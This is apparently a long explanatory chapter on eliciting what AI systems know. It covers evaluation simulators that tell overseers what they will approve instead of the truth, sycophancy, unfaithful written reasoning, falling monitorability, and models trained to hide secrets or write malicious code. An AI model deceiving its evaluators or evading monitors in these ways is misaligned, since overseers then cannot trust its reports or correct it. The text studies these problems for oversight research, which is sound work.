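Better labels make it harder, but not impossible, for a reporter to score well by simulating a human observer. Someone could operate the vault, secretly exploit one of a hundred software flaws, and then label the footage with what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would score worse whenever the observer overlooked that flaw, but one that simulated a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred, would still score well. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but some of what the predictor has learned might remain beyond what people could learn with a similar amount of computation.

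### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically, using the weather system whose wind gauge jammed. Its reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The system may be able to infer sunshine from the other readings. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against a report, but they have no record of sunshine, so they can't base a reward on whether an answer about sunshine is correct.

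An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of $Y$, the thing asked about. It is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. If $o$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ is the probability in the system's own world model, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y$$

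If the system assigns a probability of 60% to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog, its honest answer is "sunny", even if the day turns out to be foggy. The definition requires only a best guess, so the answer leaves out the 40% probability of rain or fog.

A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest but wrong for two reasons. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he lacked the information to do better. If he wrongly believes that they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call, his model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truth coincide once both problems are removed. This requires that the system's observations determine the right answer, and that the system be capable enough for Richens and Everitt's theorem to guarantee that it has a nearly accurate causal model.

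This suggests training a system to be honest by rewarding true answers. If a referee earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by always giving his honest opinion. But developers have no such review for questions they can't answer themselves.

### Two impossibility theorems

During training, an evaluator, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each answer is right. The system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict $E$, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct, regardless of what it believes. The human simulator in the vault is one example.

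Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, for some question in training, the best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth:

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid o)$$

Every agent that earns the highest possible reward is then dishonest. On such a question, the answer that earns the most reward is the one the evaluator will probably give, but a fully capable agent has an accurate world model, so it considers a different answer more likely to be true. This theorem has the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's.

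Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. It states that training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator will approve. Both goals lead to exactly the same answers throughout training, so training could produce an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere.

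### A thousand programs

In one example, Friedl and colleagues describe a system that classifies computer code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer marking its answers. Suppose the training set has 1,000 programs and the engineer judges all of them accurately. Later the system gets 1,000 new programs, of which 100 contain a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, but suppose the system can detect every flaw.

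| | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: answers the engineer marks as right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later: answers the engineer marks as right | 900 | 1,000 |
| Later: answers that are actually right | 1,000 | 900 |

The training scores give no reason to prefer either system. Having the same engineer mark the new programs would favor the simulator, because the honest system would appear to make 100 mistakes and the simulator none.

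Mistakes in the training set matter only if they follow a pattern. If the engineer mislabels 50 of the 1,000 training programs at random, neither system can predict which ones, and both score about 950. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of memory bug, and 20 programs have it, the honest system scores 980 and the simulator scores 1,000. Training then favours the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1.

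### Ways around the theorems

Unsurprisingly, a perfect training record fits more than one rule, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 fits a formula that continues with 58. The evaluation simulator is more worrying than a contrived formula like that because it imitates the process that produced the labels, so a learning program could plausibly find it. Theorem 5.2 shows that this can happen but doesn't give a probability. Theorem 5.1 is more definite, but it applies to agents that earn every available reward, and real training usually doesn't produce such agents.

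Theorem 5.2 also doesn't rule out a training method that favours honesty. Developers could penalise some property that a simulator is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, the dictionary could be longer than the model of a person.

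Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters for the amount of computation they use. This would favour a translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, over a simulator, which has to reason through the scene as a person would. The penalty fails if reasoning like a person takes little computation compared with translating from an enormous predictor. They thought that well-chosen training questions might fix this and left it for further research. They wanted a method that works in the worst case and rejected any idea for which they could describe one plausible failure, so a rejected idea could still work on real systems.

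Another approach is to base feedback on more than behaviour. If developers could tell from a system's internal activity whether it represents a program as faulty, they could reward it for answers that match that representation.

Friedl and colleagues assume in their theorems that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the developers' task easier than it really is. A predictor might instead keep track of atoms, or of something people have no word for, and contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Even a reporter biased towards honesty would then need to find the right translation.

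### Asking how sure a system is

The theorems describe what training could produce, while experiments can test how reliable existing models' reports are. A model's confidence in its own answers is a convenient place to start because researchers can check those answers.

According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. Researchers took these probabilities from the models' calculations. When a model instead writes "I am 80% sure", it is producing text like any other, and the number may have little to do with those probabilities.

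*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without having been told about the second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

Kumaran tested four models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The range was 53% to 65% when the models gave their confidence on a scale of verbal labels, and 51% to 68% when they gave it as a number from 0 to 100. On one test, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

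The written ratings were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. On the same measure, the verbal labels typically predicted that choice 13 percentage points better than they predicted correctness. For the internal probabilities, the typical difference was about 2 points.

This difference could arise even if the ratings were only rough estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, for example, its ratings would predict its choices very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the internal probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but hardly predicted correctness. So when one of these models writes that it is 90% sure, an observer learns more about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

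A model's internal activity contains at least some of the information missing from its written confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes, small models trained to read another model's internal activity, separated right answers from wrong ones 60% to 80% of the time on questions where written confidence was close to useless. The internal signal can also be weak. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activity just before the answer separated right from wrong only 59% of the time, slightly less than the model's own probabilities did.

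Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of getting a better measure of confidence from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. They asked the oracles to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. In two sample answers about the word "blue", one right and one wrong, the oracle reported 100% confidence both times. When the researchers asked the same question twenty times and measured how often the most common answer appeared, they got 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. An ordinary user can do the same with a chatbot. Repeating the question exposes guesses, but a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

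### Can a model look inside itself?

A confidence rating is one kind of report a system makes about its own state, and its value depends partly on whether the system has what philosophers call privileged access to that state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example, since people can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. If a model has no such access, its report about itself is a guess that an outsider with the same evidence could make just as well.

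Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues repeated the test with more prompts and settings. Models usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models given the same text judged the temperature at least as well.

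Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in another experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you", into two groups according to a model's internal activity as it read them. After seeing examples from each group, the model could sort new descriptions with accuracy well above chance. For one way of forming the groups, Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier with access only to the words did at least as well. For another, they trained the sorting rule on random labels, which removed its link to the descriptions' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

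The best-known evidence for introspection comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept directly to a model's internal activity. Claude models could sometimes detect the change. Nothing in the prompt revealed it, so detecting it required access to internal states. But the models may have detected only that something was unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added cases in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept. Four openly available models often mistook these cases for tampering, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, which may do better.

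Some of the evidence is more favourable. Singh and colleagues describe work by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Both results suggest that a model can store information about itself, but not necessarily that it can monitor what is currently happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using "self-modelling" for the ability to predict one's own behaviour and "introspection" only for access to internal states.

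An observer can use a model's reports about itself without settling what counts as introspection. A model that detects something unusual could give a useful warning, but its explanation of what went wrong would need separate evidence.

### Reasoning in writing

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes a model's answer, an accurate record should mention the hint. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. When researchers biased a model towards an answer in other ways, it generally gave a different reason for its answer.

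In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. So a model that doesn't mention a hint it used may not be trying to hide it, but the omission still misleads an observer.

Written reasoning is still more useful than an explanation after the fact, because the model has the text available as it works out the answer. An observer has good reason to intervene if the model writes that it plans to disable a test, but the absence of suspicious text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. This evidence may also be getting weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI also warns that such models could evade monitors,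 though it bases this warning largely on tests that told them to try.

### Letting the model write the labels

If training on an evaluator's labels can produce an evaluation simulator, developers could try training without an evaluator. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training examples. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score:

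$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; I(D)$$

The first part is high if the model can confidently predict each label $y_i$ from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same, so the second part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

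The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises. To help it escape a poor early guess, it sometimes also keeps them when the score falls, but less and less often as it goes on.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging maths solutions and at telling true claims from common misconceptions. The most relevant test for latent knowledge used a task at which the model was better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to choose the man's. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels. Models trained on the human labels did worse.

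Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a version trained on human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and coding.

The method can bring out only concepts that are already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference and did no better than chance.

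A more serious difficulty for the vault is that "what people would believe" is also a natural concept, so labels that followed it could be just as predictable from one another as labels that followed the truth. The model's success with common misconceptions is encouraging, because what people believe differs from the truth in those cases, but its training text also contains many corrections of those misconceptions. For a fact that no human has ever known, nobody could check which concept the labels had followed.

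### Telling the model who is marking

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the imperfect evaluator but describe it to the model. Each training prompt includes a label stating how reliable or biased the feedback is. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The idea is that if the model has learned to satisfy its evaluator, it will then try to satisfy the better one.

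In their first experiment, they trained a small Llama model on political writing with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked for unbiased writing on new topics. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, without this training, scored 82.0% but refused to answer more often. The labels therefore prevented some of the damage from biased training, but avoiding that training would have been better. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training examples, which may have affected the ratings.

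The second experiment studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

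The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. The method worked well in six of the nine runs, but in the other three the model remained as sycophantic as before.

Harris and colleagues present these as small demonstrations and have not yet compared the method with its main alternatives. The addition test was also easier than the guarded diamond because its training included evaluators who rewarded the model for correcting the user. Honesty earned more reward than agreement whenever $s$ was below 1. In the guarded diamond, no training label can come from an evaluator who sees tampering that people can't detect. A model told that such an evaluator is marking its answers would have to infer what the evaluator would approve, and neither experiment tested whether a model would do this.

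## Reading what a system knows from its internal states

Friedl and colleagues showed that an honest system and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers throughout training, so observers have a reason to look at what happens inside a system before it answers. Chess is a good place to start because an observer can test whether an idea taken from a chess-playing network helps anyone find better moves.

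### Concepts from a chess program

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lack. AlphaZero learned by self-play, so its representation of the game need not match that of human players. The researchers write $M$ for everything the machine represents and $H$ for everything humans represent. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains familiar ideas such as keeping the king safe. They looked for ideas in $M - H$, which only the machine represents.

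The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. In the layer they studied most, a chess position produces a list $z$ of 16,384 numbers, and a concept is a list $v$ of the same length. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied each number in $v$ by the matching number in $z$ and added the products to get $v \cdot z$. This approach has worked for many known concepts, but it would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

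AlphaZero's search supplied the examples. From any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, it should be stronger along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest $v$ that satisfies this condition:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t$$

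Here $z_t^{+}$ denotes the activations after $t$ steps of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ denotes those at the same step of a worse line. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Making this sum small sets most of the numbers to zero, so the concept is sparse. A working program also has to exclude the solution $v = 0$. If a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

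Suppose the layer had only three numbers, $(3, 1, 5)$ on the preferred line and $(1, 1, 6)$ on the worse one. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ gives scores of 3 and 1, so it meets the condition. The vector $(1, 4, 0)$ also meets it, with scores of 7 and 5, but its second number raises both scores equally, so the minimisation sets it to zero.

The researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Many of the vectors they found still described a single position or an idea that players already knew, so they used two filters to remove those vectors.

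The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each vector, the researchers collected positions that showed the concept clearly. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of such positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, this training should help the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

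The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

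A concept can pass the novelty filter even if people already know it, since players may know plans that rarely appear in recorded games. One concept that passed involved moving a bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreating it to the square where most players would have put it immediately. Human players know this trick, but its purpose here may be new, because the pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later.

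### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

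The paper gives percentages, from which the number of correct answers follows:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle in the second test than in the first. The first player's result is the hardest to attribute to luck. If that player's five correct answers had been equally likely to fall on any of the 24 puzzles, all five would have been in the second test only about 2% of the time. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved one time in sixteen.

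No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that the right move usually looked unnatural. But the scores may also understate what they learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

The study is therefore decent evidence that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples. It does not show that ordinary players could, or that the four grandmasters played better chess afterwards. The method also reveals only a handful of the concepts the network has learned.

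### Reading one fact with a probe

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token it processes, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers often use a linear probe to look for a particular piece of information in the list. To find out whether a model represents a statement as true or false, they could proceed as follows:

1. Collect statements that people have labelled true or false.
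2. Run the model on each one and record its activations $h$ at a chosen layer, for example at the last token.
3. Find the weights $w$ and the number $b$ for which the formula below gives results close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights do not change.
4. Test the formula on statements that played no part in step 3.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

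If the probe does well in step 4, the activations contain something that separates the true statements from the false ones, though it may be something other than truth.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of a language model to keep a word secret, with four versions of the training for each of five words. They then fitted a probe to identify a copy's secret word from its activations. The probe was almost always right, even when the copy was responding to an unrelated request.

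However, the examples for fitting and testing the probe came from the same 20 copies. Separate training had changed each copy in many small ways, so the probe may have identified the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva themselves warn of this, and treat the result as evidence of a trace that goes with the word, not as proof that the probe reads the word.

A probe trained to detect truth can similarly end up detecting popular belief. If most people believe all the true statements in the training set and none of the false ones, a probe for popular belief will get a perfect score. This is the same problem as with the evaluation simulator, and in the case of the guarded diamond, nobody could label the examples that would expose it.

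### When is an internal state a belief?

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right about subjects on which the model is well informed.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "Lyon is in France" as true, it should mark "Lyon is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
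- **Use.** The model's output should depend on it.

These criteria are stricter than the working definition of knowledge used so far, which requires only that a system can use the information to answer or act correctly. They would rule out many accidental patterns. For example, a probe that had learned to detect the word "not" might separate one set of true and false statements very well but would fail on a different set.

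The criteria are less help in distinguishing what a model believes from its representation of what most people believe. Popular belief is fairly accurate on everyday subjects, mostly coherent, and available for nearly every topic. A model trained to please its users might well use its representation of popular belief when choosing an answer. That representation could therefore do reasonably well on all four criteria.

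The last criterion is the most useful in practice because researchers can test it by changing an internal state and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Schut and colleagues did this with known chess concepts and found that strengthening a concept could help AlphaZero solve puzzles that required it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To compare methods of finding hidden knowledge, researchers need models with secrets that they already know. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds in 2025. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe them:

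- **Secret word.** Each of 20 models gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never writes it.
- **User's gender.** The model answers as if its user were of one particular gender, and denies having this information when asked.
- **Hidden instruction.** The model receives an instruction in encoded form along with an ordinary request. It follows the instruction without revealing it.

Some of the auditing methods used only text, and others used the model's internal activity. In all three settings, the best text-only method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". This may work because the model was trained to hide the secret in its own replies, but not in text it writes as the user.

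Among the internal methods, the logit lens worked best for the secret word and the hidden instruction. It treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, to see which words they would produce. For the user's gender, the best internal method was based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

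The best internal method found the secret word only 4% of the time but the hidden instruction 52% of the time. In at least one of the three settings, having the model continue the user's message beat every internal method, including the one Karvonen and colleagues later developed. Access to a model's internal activity can therefore be less useful than a well-chosen prompt.

### Activation oracles

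Activation oracles, which Torrielli and colleagues tested for confidence, are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles to take activations as part of their input. An observer can ask an oracle anything in ordinary words, without the new labelled examples that a probe needs for every question.

The observer first runs the model under study and records some activations. The oracle then receives a question, such as "What is the secret word?", preceded by a few placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

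$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ and $\lVert v \rVert$ are the lengths of $h$ and $v$. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its original length.

Each oracle started as a copy of the model it would later read. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds of task. It answered questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to use, and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. It also predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. This last task can use any text and needs no hand-written labels.

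The researchers trained the oracles only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on the models with secrets. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

In another test, the researchers trained models on the lives of 100 fictional people, including each person's favourite food and sport. They then gave a model only "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

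The models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The oracles did much worse, but the activations for the name alone may not have contained the answers. A model may retrieve someone's favourite food, for example, only when a question calls for it.

### Is the oracle reading the model or the text?

Activations also carry information about the surrounding words. If an observer asks the oracle whether a model finds an essay persuasive, the oracle could reconstruct parts of the essay from the activations and judge those instead. Its answer might be sensible but tell the observer nothing about the model's assessment. Researchers call this text inversion. The secret-word test guards against it because the word appears nowhere in the text.

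Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train oracles to do more than this. During training, they split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it a question about the second. Another language model chose the question to be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone.

These questions and several smaller changes raised the oracle's score on the researchers' own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. The new questions produced the largest single gain. The oracle's answers also became more specific and contained fewer made-up details. But Bauer and colleagues report that oracles' answers still frequently contain made-up information, and that an observer can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

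They also found that poor scoring can make an oracle look worse than it is, because one-word answers can hide information the oracle has. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it answered "No" to nearly everything. But when the researchers compared a sycophantic case with an ordinary one, the oracle leaned further towards "Yes" for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

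### Confident mistakes and blind spots

Oracles give their wrong answers as fluently as their right ones. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to find secret words and then state their confidence as a number. One wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time. Depending on the oracle, the stated numbers ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 40% and 53% of the time, which is about the same as chance.

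When the researchers made the oracles choose from the list of 20 possible words, accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong answers in free text had been words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". The probability an oracle assigned to its chosen word was higher for right answers than for wrong ones more than 90% of the time.

An auditor looking for a goal that nobody suspects has no such list, but repeating the question helps. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases.

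It would be natural to expect an oracle to improve if it trained on the very model that it has to read. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They tested three kinds of oracle on their models with secret words, and the effect was clearest for models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the secret-word task:

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Secret word named correctly |
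|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" became especially bad at finding "leaf". When the researchers put both "leaf" and "moon" into one model, this oracle could still find "moon", and an oracle trained on "moon" had the reverse problem.

A probe could still detect the missing word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing the effects of training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer. Perhaps the word was present in the activations throughout training but was hardly ever the right answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to leave it out.

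The differences were much smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, and the experiment covered only five words and one base model. The results still give auditors good reason to test an oracle on known secrets before taking its failure to report a secret as evidence that there is none.

### The Jacobian lens

Probes and oracles learn from examples that somebody chose. The Jacobian lens instead uses the model's own calculations to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

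Suppose someone makes a tiny change to the activations at layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the activations at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. A table of numbers called the Jacobian records how much each number at the last layer changes for a small change in each number at layer $\ell$. The researchers averaged this table over many tokens in 1,000 texts:

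$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the token where the change happens, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. In a single text, an activation may affect a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging identifies the words the activation tends to produce in general.

To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a probability for each token:

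$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

$W_U$ is the model's table for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers because the model represents information differently there.

The result is a ranked list of words. For the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

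### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word in the lens could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation pointed in the direction for "spider" and how much in the direction for "ant". They then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that had an unstated middle step, and the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the 8, and that the swap didn't work just because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer.

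A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps were least successful for questions about numbers.

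The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that the lens can read. It contains whatever one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25. It usually accounts for a small fraction of the variation in the activations, and never more than 10%.

To test whether this small part had a special role, the researchers derived concept representations by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then swapped each part separately in two tests. In one, the model had to name something it had chosen, such as a sport, and in the other, answer a question with an unstated middle step.

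| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the representation lay outside the J-space, but that part had little effect on either task, and most of its effect disappeared when it could no longer influence the J-space. This is strong evidence that the model uses what the lens finds, at least for these tasks.

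Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. In that theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when many parts of the brain can use it at once. The researchers accept that a language model lacks several features the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

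### What the lens leaves out

Models use a great deal of information without passing it through the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

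The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these cases, so its presence does not show that the model is using it for the task. The absence of a word also does not show that the model lacks the information. When a model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer.

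A word can also appear in the lens for reasons other than belief. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept sometimes appeared, although it almost never did when they gave no instruction about it. The lens only has entries for single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express.

The lens can still give an auditor leads that the model's text does not contain. In some safety tests, it showed the words "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it had not before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

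These leads were easier to interpret because the researchers knew how they had set up the tests and, for the malicious code, how they had trained the model. In the guarded vault, the word "safe" in the lens could represent either the diamond's real state or what a person watching would conclude. Swapping it for "stolen" might change the system's answer in either case.

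## Oversight by people who know less than the system

No method can reliably establish what a system knows. Developers still have to grade its work during training, companies have to decide whether to release it, and governments have to decide what to require of both groups.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model that trains on a weaker model's answers can end up better than its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people train systems more capable than themselves. Their method has three steps:

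1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. Then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do.

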